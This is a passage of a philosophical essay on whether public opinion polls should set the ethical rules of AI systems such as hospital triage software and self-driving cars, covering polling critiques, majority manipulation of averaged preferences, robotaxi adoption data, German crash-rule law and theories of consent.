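In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), the sociologist Herbert Blumer argues that pollsters misunderstand what public opinion is. In his view, society consists of unions, companies, churches and other groups with unequal influence, and opinion forms as their leaders argue and pressure officials. A poll instead treats society as separate individuals who count equally. It doesn't show whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant labourer, or whether they will act on their opinion. Blumer says polls predict elections well because people vote separately and their votes count equally.

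Blumer is right that an official who wants to predict trouble needs to know who is organised. But if the question is whether people have a fair say, it is an advantage that a poll counts the archbishop and the labourer equally. Blumer calls the idea that public opinion ought to be an equal count a "dubious proposal for social reform", and would accept such a count only as a supplement to the ordinary process. Verba's case for polls is a moderate version of that reform.

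Blumer's point about organisation still matters for the rest of the checklist. A disability association can demand a different question, publish its objections and return next year, while a poll respondent has no further part in the decision once the call ends.

Pierre Bourdieu, in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), objects to three assumptions behind polling: that everyone can form an opinion on any question, that all opinions have equal force, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. In the French surveys he examined, women left questions unanswered more often than men, and the gap was wider on more political questions. Pollsters hide this difference when they calculate percentages only from those who answered. If 300 of the hospital's 1,000 respondents say they don't know and 400 of the rest favour the ranking, the hospital can report 57 per cent support among those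 who gave an opinion or 40 per cent among all respondents.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented deliberative polling, worries that people answer polls on issues they know little about. A citizen with one vote among millions has little reason to study an issue, and a survey respondent has even less. He often cites a survey in which about a third of respondents gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", a law the researchers had made up. In his view, an ordinary poll shows what people think when they know little, while a deliberative poll shows what they would think after learning more. The first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994, brought together a random sample of British people for a weekend to discuss crime.

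Uninformed citizens may vote, so ignorance does not take away anyone's right to a say. Fishkin's criticism is stronger as a complaint on the respondents' behalf. Even a perfectly random poll gives a resident who answers a call during dinner a poor opportunity to use the influence it offers.

### Does the lack of a vote defeat authority?

A decision can have authority over people who had no vote on it, as the decisions of courts, central banks and medical regulators do. A jury is an even closer parallel to a poll because its members are chosen largely by lot. Those twelve people can settle a case for a whole city, and residents accept the verdict without being asked.

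But the jury has its power because legislators the residents could vote for gave it that power, and judges can overturn some of its mistakes. The hospital's poll could gain authority in the same way. If an elected city council decided that a random sample of residents should choose the ranking, the woman would have had a say in choosing that procedure and could campaign to change it. If the manager commissioned the survey on her own initiative, the woman had no such say.

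Some theorists think selection by lot can confer authority more directly. Landemore, in *Open Democracy* (2020), defends assemblies of randomly selected citizens as a form of representation, because everyone has an equal chance of serving. In a city of 500,000, each resident would have a one-in-500 chance of joining a sample of 1,000. Cristina Lafont replies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that everyone else would have to defer blindly to those chosen. If members of an assembly changed their minds after hearing the evidence, most residents would still hold the opinions the members had abandoned, and nobody would have given them reasons to change.

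Lafont's objection seems right about binding decisions, since a poll alone can't settle the matter without a vote. But the sample's opinion still matters. A public official who rejects a well-run poll should still explain why, because she has learned what many of the people she serves want. That duty is weaker than a duty to obey, and it falls on the official rather than on the woman who disagrees.

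### Who the public is

A company whose chatbot has users in a hundred countries cannot identify its public as easily as a city hospital can. One common principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that taking this principle seriously could mean giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. A chatbot's rules may affect someone who has never used it, such as a job applicant whose application it assesses. A narrower principle gives a say only to the people a rule governs, but it might leave out that applicant and would leave out many pedestrians who share the road with self-driving cars.

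Counting users from different countries together creates another problem. Suppose a product has 80 million users in one country and 20 million in another. In the large country 65 per cent favour a rule, and in the small one 90 per cent oppose it. If everyone else in the small country favours it, the rule has 52 million supporters in the large country and 2 million in the small one, so it wins with 54 per cent of all users. The small country's users could reasonably ask why people abroad should decide how the product treats them.

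Different rules for each country would solve this for matters that stay within borders, such as how a chatbot discusses local religious customs. They would not help with a system that might cause harm everywhere, and they could leave a persecuted minority without protection from a local majority. The poll results cannot determine which of these arrangements to use.

### Whether a private company owes people a say

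Most private decisions need no public vote. A baker who ignores her neighbours' opinions of her bread wrongs nobody. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI does not in itself create a demand for democratic legitimation, and that new forms of participation would duplicate existing institutions. He adds that participation imposes burdens that can create injustice, and that the public may overlook moral problems. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the government bodies that make and carry out policy.

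His point about duplication is strong in the hospital's case, since legislators, courts and health regulators already have power over how hospitals treat patients. It is weaker for a chatbot company with users in countries whose governments have little power over it. The time and effort of taking part count more against meetings, which favour people with free time, than against surveys, which Verba recommends because they require so little of people.

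Whether AI needs democratic legitimation probably depends on the product and on how easily people can avoid it. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone can often use another, but a pedestrian cannot opt out of the risk from a company's cars, and a patient on a stretcher cannot choose a hospital with different software. In these cases a private decision looks more like a law. Robert Dahl made a related argument in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in companies. But he wanted to give power to employees, who have to follow managers' orders, and his argument does not automatically apply to customers or passers-by.

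Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. In the technology industry it often means giving more people access to AI or its benefits. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* objects that democracy centres on a fair, free and equal procedure for deciding issues of public concern, and that a company can fail to provide such a procedure even if everyone can use its product.

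Companies may also have their own reasons to consult people. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) argues that democratic processes can bring legitimacy and public support, and may cost a company much less than reacting to regulation. These reasons would disappear if the process became expensive or unpopular with investors, and they do not establish that anyone is owed a say. If pedestrians are owed a say, the company should not be free to withdraw it, which suggests that they should get it through legislation rather than a survey the company controls.

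### What averaging does to a minority

Even if everyone takes part, the method of combining answers can favour one group. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examine how Noothigattu and colleagues' averaging affects a minority. Their model has two groups, and members of the same group all agree. Each group weights every feature of an outcome, and its weights form an arrow of length 1. The angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree about half of cases, and groups 120 degrees apart disagree about two-thirds.

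The system averages the arrows, counting each group in proportion to its size. Among the disputed cases, the minority gets its way in this share:

angle between the average and the majority ÷ angle between the minority and the majority.

Suppose 70 per cent of residents care only about recovery and 30 per cent only about time spent waiting. The average gives recovery a weight of 0.7 and waiting a weight of 0.3, so its arrow is about 23 degrees from the majority's. The minority then wins 23/90, or 26 per cent of disputes, slightly less than its share of the population. The formula gives a worse result when the groups disagree more:

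| Share of cases in dispute | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 28% | 18% |
| One-half | 26% | 16% |
| Two-thirds | 21% | 12% |
| Five-sixths | 13% | 6% |

These figures assume honest answers. If the majority works out how the system combines answers, its members can falsely claim that a long wait should count against a patient, reporting weights of 0.90 for recovery and −0.43 for waiting. The new average for waiting is 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or approximately zero, so waiting time drops out of the software's formula and the minority loses every dispute. The minority cannot counter this by exaggerating, because it already gives waiting as much weight as the system allows.

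Feffer and colleagues prove that this result is general within their model. The majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' answers are stable, meaning that neither group could do better by changing its own. Sometimes no stable answers exist, because the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed. With a 70 to 30 split, this happens once they disagree on more than about 86 per cent of cases.

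Group members can sway a poll with dishonest answers without conspiring, but they need to know roughly how large each group is and where the average lies. Few visitors to the Moral Machine had reason to work this out, since they had no grounds to think their clicks would program a car. Telling residents that the survey will decide the ranking makes it fairer in one respect, because they then know their answers will count. But it also gives them a reason to learn how the groups are likely to answer, which makes the survey more vulnerable to dishonest answers.

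Other methods have drawbacks too. If the software took the median weight for each feature instead of the average, neither group could gain by lying, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone answered honestly. If it drew one resident at random and followed her preferences, a 30 per cent minority would have a 30 per cent chance of getting its way and nobody would have a reason to lie. But that method ignores everyone except the person drawn, and critics think it leaves too much to chance for a momentous decision.

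The complaint about averaging also assumes that a minority should win disputes in proportion to its size, but an equal vote does not guarantee anyone a share of the wins. In a referendum on each case, the 30 per cent who care about waiting would win none, so honest averaging treats them better than the procedure most people consider democratic. But losing is easier to accept when different people lose on different questions, and in this model the same people lose every time.

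### How a sponsor can shape the result

The sponsor of a poll has far more ways to change its result than respondents who misreport their views. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, sorts these ways by the decision they affect. Designers can give a say only to likely allies, measure opinion with loaded questions or too few options, or combine answers in a way that helps one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander. Outsiders can hack the system or mislead the people it consults.

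Abuse is hardest to detect when it involves no obvious cheating. A manager could have respectable reasons for surveying all residents, only patients, or patients and their families. Suppose she tries all three and finds that ranking by recovery wins only in the survey of all residents. She can then choose that group to get the answer she wanted and publicly defend the choice on principle. Baum compares such biased systems to the sham elections that authoritarian rulers use to claim legitimacy.

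Publishing the sample, questions and method of counting before anyone answers would prevent the manager from choosing among them afterwards. But trying to change the result can be acceptable, as with campaigning and moral argument. As Baum points out, designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and they cannot get it from the poll whose fairness is in question.

### Limits on what the majority may decide

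Theories of equal say also limit what a majority may do. Christiano argues that a democratic decision loses its authority if it denies some people equal standing, for example by taking away their vote or basic liberties. He also worries about persistent minorities, who lose so consistently that the procedure no longer treats them as equals. If the hospital put every rule to a survey and disabled patients lost each time, they would be such a minority, even though their answers counted equally.

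Waldron is more reluctant to limit majorities. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he argues that people disagree about rights too, and that judges settle their own disagreements by majority vote. This argument does not justify a poll that overrides a minority's rights, because Waldron assumes a society with a working elected legislature, where members debate bills in public and most citizens take rights seriously. A survey involves no debate, and its respondents may never learn that a right is at stake.

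The hospital's manager should therefore remove some options before the poll, such as ranking patients by race. If she relied only on her own opinion, she would be using the control over the agenda that makes polls easy to manipulate. A discrimination law, where one exists, gives her a better basis for the limit, because elected legislators passed the law and patients can enforce it in court. Even a ranking that looks neutral in the questionnaire, such as one by recovery, may turn away most patients with a particular disability, so she should test the rule on past cases and let the patients it would exclude challenge it before the software uses it.

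## Test the argument from public acceptance: self-driving cars

A manufacturer who appeals to acceptance argues that people will refuse to use her cars if they dislike how the cars behave in a crash. In full, the argument runs:

1. Self-driving cars would save many lives.
2. They will save those lives only if many people use them and tolerate them on the roads.
3. People will reject cars whose crash rules they dislike.
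4. Manufacturers and regulators should therefore let public opinion set the crash rules, even where ethicists disagree.

Awad and colleagues, the Moral Machine team, assert the third step outright when they write that people's willingness to buy self-driving cars and tolerate them "will depend on the palatability of the ethical rules that are adopted". *Sample Project*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development web page about the Moral Machine, suggests that such research may even be necessary for the cars to be widely adopted.

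The team don't take the fourth step themselves, since they want public opinion to inform policy rather than decide it. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan add that officials could either move the rules towards people's preferences or try to persuade people to change those preferences, and they decline to choose between the two.

To reach the fourth step, a defender must show that following public opinion would lead to fewer deaths than resisting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-driving cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year once most people used them, and that the rule ethicists recommend would save 20 more lives a year than the rule the public likes. If the ethicists' rule delayed adoption by one year, it would take 500 years to make up for the 10,000 extra deaths. If it caused no delay, following the public would lead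 to 20 more deaths a year with no benefit in return. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether crash rules affect adoption.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

The main evidence that they do comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of Americans, run between June and November 2015 with 1,928 participants in total. The surveys asked, in different ways, about a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

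| Question | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes | Minimising deaths |
| How likely would you be to buy each kind of car, if you and a relative were the passengers? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers | Protecting passengers |
| Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario | No such law |
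| Would you consider buying a car under such a law? | Median of 21 out of 100 with the law, 59 without it | No such law |

In another of the surveys, 267 people divided 100 points among several crash rules. They gave the rule of killing the passenger to save ten pedestrians a median of 50 points for how moral it was and 50 for how comfortable they were with other cars following it, but only 33 when they said what they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is better off if everyone else's car minimises deaths and her own protects her.

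Following the public could therefore mean two incompatible things. A manufacturer who follows people's moral opinions will build a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten pedestrians, while one who follows what they would buy will build a car that doesn't. Someone who argues from public acceptance has to choose the second car, because a car can't save lives if nobody buys it. But that choice overrides the moral opinion of about three-quarters of the respondents, so on this question the argument from acceptance counts against basing the norm on a poll of moral opinion.

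The Moral Machine is also a poor source for the sales forecast that the argument needs. Visitors to the site chose what the car should do, and they spared pedestrians slightly more often than passengers. They were not asked what they would pay for, which a manufacturer should ask to predict sales.

Savulescu and colleagues say that if the public is reluctant to buy a more ethical car, the government can offer incentives or even use coercion, because leaving it to the market would let everyone free-ride on other people's sacrifices. The survey on regulation gives some reason for caution about coercion, since people can respond to a law on self-driving cars by keeping their old ones. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law might lose more lives by delaying adoption than it saved in crashes. They did not test incentives, such as a subsidy or cheaper insurance.

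The psychologist Kurt Gray doubts the conflict matters so much. He told Science News that accidents would still decline if every driverless car protected its passengers, because the cars wouldn't speed, text or drive drunk. If he is right, most of the benefit comes from safer ordinary driving, and a society could get it under either rule.

All these figures also reflect stated intentions about a product that respondents had never used. Even the car that protected its passengers scored only 50 out of 100, which means many people were reluctant for other reasons. Bonnefon and colleagues say that they measured public feelings at the very beginning of a new issue and that those feelings might not last.

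### Whether the dilemmas put people off

Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that publicising crash dilemmas reduces adoption, and that the Moral Machine is largely responsible for the conflict it was meant to help resolve.

Furey and Hill begin with cases that the website left out. Most people think it is wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others. They also think a parent may refuse to divert a trolley from five strangers onto her own four children. In a third case, a car with failed brakes will hit either a driver who is wearing a seatbelt or one who isn't. The belted driver is more likely to survive, so a car that minimised deaths would steer towards her, which seems to punish her for being careful. Furey and Hill conclude that ordinary morality is not simply a matter of minimising deaths.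 A car that protects the buyer's family may then be both moral and easy to sell.

They add that the website made people associate self-driving cars with a rare kind of crash, when human error causes most crashes and the cars would remove much of that error. People believe they must choose between a moral car and a safe one for their family, so they resist a technology that would save lives even if it got every dilemma wrong.

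The first part of this argument is stronger against the rule of minimising deaths than against the survey results. In one of the 2015 surveys, imagining a family member in the car with them lowered respondents' moral rating of the sacrifice, but the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale. People can think that a parent may protect her children and still think it more moral for the car to save the larger number, so the conflict between what they judge moral and what they would buy remains. The website can't have caused that conflict, because the surveys finished seven months before the site opened. Furey and Hill answer a similar point about timing by saying that if the misunderstanding is older than the project, it needs correcting all the more.

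In their work on the opt-out problem, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether reading about crash dilemmas deters people from self-driving cars. They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 369 finished the survey, and randomly assigned them to read three dilemmas either before or after answering four questions about the cars. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading them first made no clear difference to excitement, fear, expected safety or willingness to buy. The statistical evidence for no effect was fairly good for expected safety and willingness to buy but weak for excitement, which was somewhat lower among those who read the dilemmas first.

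This is good evidence that reading a few dilemmas doesn't immediately frighten people away. It can't rule out an effect from years of headlines, which is closer to what Furey and Hill describe. The experiment also didn't tell people how the car would resolve the dilemmas. People who don't mind reading about a dilemma may still refuse a car once they learn that it would sacrifice them.

### What happened when robotaxis arrived

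In 2015 respondents had to guess how they would react to cars that hardly anyone could ride in. Many Americans can now hail one. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). The service had reached 15 American cities by October (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). In California alone, its passengers took 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, a state record (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

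Waymo's ridership grew tenfold without any agreement on how its cars should choose between a passenger and a pedestrian in a crash, although Awad and colleagues wrote that "we need to agree beforehand" on how cars should resolve such dilemmas. Waymo does not ask passengers to approve a crash rule before they get in, and most of them probably couldn't say whom the car would put first.

But the growth does not refute the third step. Passengers who don't know the crash rule have not shown that they would accept one they disliked. The figures also leave out everyone who refuses to ride. And Waymo is still small, since half a million rides is about what Uber provides in half an hour. The evidence shows that a service can grow while its crash rules remain obscure, but not what would happen if a company publicised an unpopular one.

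Robotaxis also change whose acceptance matters. The 2015 surveys asked about buying a car, which is a large expense and a commitment for years. With a robotaxi, the company owns the car and the passenger only chooses a ride. Someone who would never buy a car that might sacrifice her child could still ride home from a restaurant in one.

Other obstacles to adoption have nothing to do with whom a car would spare. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. People also can't use a service that doesn't operate where they live. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company made this expansion within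 a week in October 2026. It made driverless rides available to people who previously had no chance to accept or reject them.

The first step of the argument has better support than it had in 2015. In a 2025 study, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found about 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company was judging its own product, so independent confirmation would help. American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles, so the distance is also too short to measure lives saved directly.

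Many people still don't trust self-driving cars. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust one enough to ride in it, and about six in ten said they would be afraid to. This fear is not evidence that people dislike the rules the cars follow in a crash. In Bonnefon and colleagues' survey of 369 people, those who loved technology were more willing to buy a self-driving car and expected it to be safer, while women were more afraid than men. How much people already knew about crash dilemmas made almost no difference to their fear or their willingness to buy once the researchers controlled for such characteristics.

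Officials have mostly reacted to ordinary driving. Liberal.gr reports that American safety agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and that San Francisco officials worry about stalled cars that police or firefighters have to move. The most serious loss of public permission followed a crash in that city in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The car had failed to recognise that someone was underneath it, and the company had not been open about what happened, but the car had not sacrificed one person for another.

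### Germany's ban on weighing people by age

Germany chose a crash rule that conflicts with the preference for the young reported in the Moral Machine study, though Bigman and Gray dispute that preference. The German commission's 2017 rules prohibit distinctions by age and other personal features. They also forbid people who take part in creating the risks of travel to sacrifice people who don't.

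In 2021 the German parliament wrote the main prohibition into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires driverless vehicles to have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The European Union adopted a similar ban in 2022, in its technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Those rules also forbid cars to prioritize protecting the people inside over protecting people outside. European regulators have therefore rejected both the popular preference for the young and the passenger-protecting car that Bonnefon and colleagues' American respondents preferred to buy.

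If the third step were true of every crash rule, these laws should discourage people from using the cars. This prediction has not yet had a real test in Germany. In 2025, companies in Hamburg were still testing automated vehicles with safety drivers on board, so the public had hardly any driverless cars to reject. Awad and colleagues predict a backlash if a car kills a child whom a different rule would have saved. Such a crash may never happen, and if it did, investigators would have to reconstruct the car's options before anyone could blame the rule.

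There is also reason to expect less resistance to the ban on age than to a rule about passengers. Someone buying a car has an obvious personal interest in whether it would sacrifice her, but much less in whether it would distinguish between two strangers in the road, whatever she thinks is right. The 2015 surveys support the third step only for the choice between passengers and pedestrians. They provide no evidence that anyone would refuse a car because it ignored age, nor do they for most of the other preferences that the Moral Machine measured, including those about status, fitness and gender.

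German regulators also had a reason that did not depend on forecasts. In 2006 the country's constitutional court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent people on board, even to save people on the ground, because doing so would violate the passengers' human dignity. A regulator who agrees with this reasoning can accept that a ban on weighing lives might reduce sales and still think the cars must obey it.

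### Acceptance and acceptability

A community may accept a technology that is ethically unacceptable, as the philosopher Behnam Taebi explains in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017). For example, the technology may endanger people in other countries or future generations, whom a survey of the community would miss. Taebi thinks good policy requires studying both social acceptance and ethical acceptability, because ethical analysis that ignores what the people affected think also leaves out relevant facts.

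In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues imagine conventional cars that kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two programs for self-driving cars would each reduce the total to 20 deaths. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. The difference could come from how much room the cars leave when they pass a bicycle, without any car having to make a dramatic choice between victims.

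If buyers compared the two programs' records, most would probably choose B, which is far safer for them. B would then win more acceptance, and it might save more lives overall if A sold badly enough. But nearly all of B's benefit goes to passengers, while cyclists face almost the same danger as before. Sales figures don't show whether that division of the benefit is fair, which is a question about acceptability. The cyclists also never agreed to the risk, which raises a separate problem about consent.

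Regulators have faced a physical version of this problem. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that many regulators banned bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they caused disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. The drivers who bought bull bars had accepted them, but the regulators decided that this was not enough.

Hubert Etienne objects more generally to how people use ethics to promote self-driving cars. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarises Etienne's argument that manufacturers have no sound basis for using moral considerations to press for favourable regulation. The usual claim is that governments should help the cars reach the market because human drivers kill many people. Etienne replies that the money spent developing the cars could relieve starvation, that the cars would kill different people from those human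 drivers would have killed, and that a system which undermines the value of individuals wrongs huge numbers of people every day.

Rigley finds these replies less convincing than Etienne's criticism of the Moral Machine, and the first two are weak. The first would count against almost any expensive product, since the money could have fed someone. The second would count against seatbelts, which also change who dies in crashes, yet few people think that is a reason to do without them. The third is stronger, but it applies only if the cars' rules undermine the value of individuals, as a rule that ranked people by status might.

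His suspicion about leverage is more persuasive when applied to polls. A manufacturer profits from selling self-driving cars whether or not they save lives, so it has a motive to cite moral opinion only when that helps sales. If a company advertises its respect for public values but builds a car that always protects the passenger, which most of the 2015 respondents thought less moral, it is using the public's moral opinion as a marketing tool. Its motive would not make the cars less safe, but a regulator should ask for evidence that they save lives rather than rely on the poll.

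### When acceptance gives no reason to follow the poll

A manufacturer who chooses a rule because the public will accept it is relying only on the consequences of that rule in one market at one time. Based on their findings, Awad and colleagues expect a rule that favours law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers to be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but to cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. If acceptance were the only consideration, the manufacturer should change the rule from country to country and whenever opinion shifted.

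Other considerations can also outweigh the argument from public acceptance. Even if cars that favoured the buyer's own ethnic group sold so well that they sped up the adoption of self-driving cars and saved lives, hardly anyone would want a government to allow them. A ban on all manufacturers offering the option would at least stop companies from using it to compete for customers.

The reason disappears where people can't refuse. Patients on stretchers can't choose another hospital, so the hospital's manager can't appeal to their acceptance the way a carmaker appeals to her customers'. Her position would be different if the software allocated donated kidneys. Bonnefon and colleagues note that people who dislike how an algorithm distributes organs can decline to become donors, which would leave fewer kidneys for everyone.

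A company that makes this argument should therefore produce evidence about its own rule. A robotaxi service could give all its new customers the same general safety information, describe its crash rule to a random half of them, and compare how often the two halves ride over the next six months. It could also survey pedestrians and cyclists, who cannot show their objections by riding less. If a large enough trial found that telling customers the rule made no difference to ridership, and pedestrians and cyclists showed no sign of resisting it, public acceptance would give the company no reason to replace the rule with a more popular one.

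## Separate acceptance from consent

Suppose the robotaxi company runs that trial and finds that customers ride just as often once they know its crash rule. The company has learned that they put up with the rule. But people put up with many things they never permitted, so the company still doesn't know whether it may expose its customers to the risk, let alone the other people on the street.

Consent changes what others may do. An operation that would otherwise be assault is treatment if the patient has agreed to it. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. The person consenting also takes on an obligation not to interfere. Simmons holds that consent must be knowing and intentional, so people must understand what they are agreeing to, and voluntary,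 so they must have a real chance to refuse. Consent can also be tacit. If a committee chair proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, members who keep quiet have consented, because everyone knows what silence means and anyone can easily speak up.

People also use "consent" to mean an attitude of approval, but according to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, Simmons considers this sense irrelevant to political obligation. A committee member who keeps quiet because she is embarrassed to be the only objector has consented without approving. A man who tells a pollster that appendix operations are a good idea has not consented to have one.

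Most moral surveys measure acceptance. A respondent who says a hospital should rank patients by their chance of recovery is giving her opinion of a general rule. To get her consent, the hospital would have to ask whether it may rank *her* that way, explain what this would mean if she arrived with failing lungs, and let her refuse without losing her chance of treatment. The last condition is hard to meet when patients compete for the same ventilators, because exempting her affects the others.

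### The buyer, the passenger and the pedestrian

When a self-driving car is designed to protect the people inside whenever it cannot protect everyone, the buyer comes closer to consenting to that rule than anyone else it affects. She can compare models, take her time and sign a contract. But if the manufacturer never explained the rule, signing the contract doesn't count as consenting to it. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Driverless Cars Think* points out that developers have to choose which values a car puts first, for instance when driving safely would mean breaking the law, and calls for debate about what developers should have to disclose. Even a fully informed buyer can accept risks only for herself, not for strangers the car might endanger.

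The passenger in a robotaxi is a harder case. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* describes a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor normally enters to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. Instead of an intention, Raz therefore requires the visitor to believe that entering changes her rights or duties towards others, that it does so because she enters with that belief, and that onlookers will understand it this way. By that standard, a passenger who reads on the screen that boarding means accepting the crash rule could consent by getting in, even if all she wants is to go home. A clause in terms of service she never opened would not be enough. T. R. Edward goes further and argues that unintentional consent is possible, which Simmons calls absurd.

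The pedestrian has not bought or boarded anything. The company might reply that she knows driverless cars use the street and walks there anyway. The philosopher John Locke similarly argued that merely being in a country's territory expresses willingness to obey its laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts David Hume's reply that one might as well say a man consents to a ship captain's authority when he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Likewise, the pedestrian can avoid the cars only by staying indoors.

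Simmons adds that if residence counts as consent, every government is legitimate, including the worst. Likewise, if walking down a street counted as consent to the risks of traffic, pedestrians would be consenting even to the risk from a car whose maker knew the brakes were faulty.

Self-driving cars endanger pedestrians without their consent, but so do human drivers, and few people think that each trip to the shops is a wrong. So a self-driving car doesn't necessarily wrong every pedestrian. If a risk were permissible only when everyone exposed to it agreed, one refusal could make driving impermissible. In a city of 500,000, if each resident had a one-in-1,000 chance of refusing, about 500 would refuse. Something other than consent must make ordinary traffic permissible, such as laws that limit the danger fairly.

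### A majority cannot consent for someone else

A poll showing that most pedestrians agree would not solve the problem. Simmons explains why Thomas Hobbes, Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau were tempted to think that majority consent could. They based a government's authority on the consent of the people it governs, but they also assumed that a government is legitimate either for all its citizens or for none. One person's refusal could therefore have made it illegitimate for everyone. Letting the majority's consent bind everyone avoids that result, but it contradicts their starting idea that only a person's own consent can bind her.

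The same contradiction would arise at the hospital. If 60 per cent of residents favoured ranking patients by their chance of recovery, and their answers counted as consent, each would have consented only for herself. The woman whose father has a poor chance of recovery would not have consented, and her neighbours can't consent for her.

Simmons points out that a government could be legitimate for some citizens and not for others, an obvious way out that, as far as he knows, none of these philosophers tried. Some AI systems, such as chatbots, could similarly follow different rules for different users, if each user's choice affects only that user. This is harder for a self-driving car, because the rule a passenger prefers also affects the risk to pedestrians.

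Defenders of majority rule can answer that the dissenter consented earlier, to the procedure. Simmons thinks this is what Hobbes, and probably Locke, meant. The founders of a society unanimously agree to let a majority choose the government, and those who lose the vote are bound by their own agreement. *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law* quotes Locke's phrase for this agreement, "to submit to the determination of the majority". But on Simmons's reading, the agreement binds only the people who made it, so later generations need to give their own consent.

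A poll could have this kind of authority in a club or housing cooperative whose members agreed, when they joined, to decide by vote how the building's cameras use face recognition, but residents of a city have made no such agreement with the hospital.

Davis (2017) defends a more lenient reading of Locke in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*. He treats tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that someone has actually consented, and says that express consent comes chiefly from seeking to vote. On this reading, a resident who asked to take part in a survey she knew was binding might have consented to its result. But pollsters usually approach respondents, and rarely tell them that the result will bind anyone. The woman who tells the hospital that its ranking is unjust has also rebutted any presumption that she agreed.

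### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

Another response replaces actual agreement with what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". For example, a homeowner who would have accepted an offer for her house last year has not sold it if nobody made one.

This objection is decisive if hypothetical consent is supposed to give permission, but hypothetical consent can instead be used to test whether a rule is fair. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. To apply his test, we compare the objections individuals could raise to each rule, without counting how many people would raise them.

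This can differ widely from the result of a poll. In an example from Awad and colleagues, Program A kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, while Program B kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Suppose there are a million passengers and 100,000 cyclists. Each passenger's risk of death is then 14 in a million higher under A, while each cyclist's is 140 in a million higher under B. If everyone voted for their own safety, B would win by ten to one. Yet each cyclist's objection to B is ten times as strong as any passenger's objection to A.

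The result depends on comparing risks before anyone knows who will die. Some philosophers would instead compare the losses of the people who are killed, and a dead passenger has lost as much as a dead cyclist. A passenger might also say that cyclists chose a dangerous way to travel. Scanlon's test requires the manufacturer to answer these arguments, but people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about which objections are reasonable.

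### Public reason

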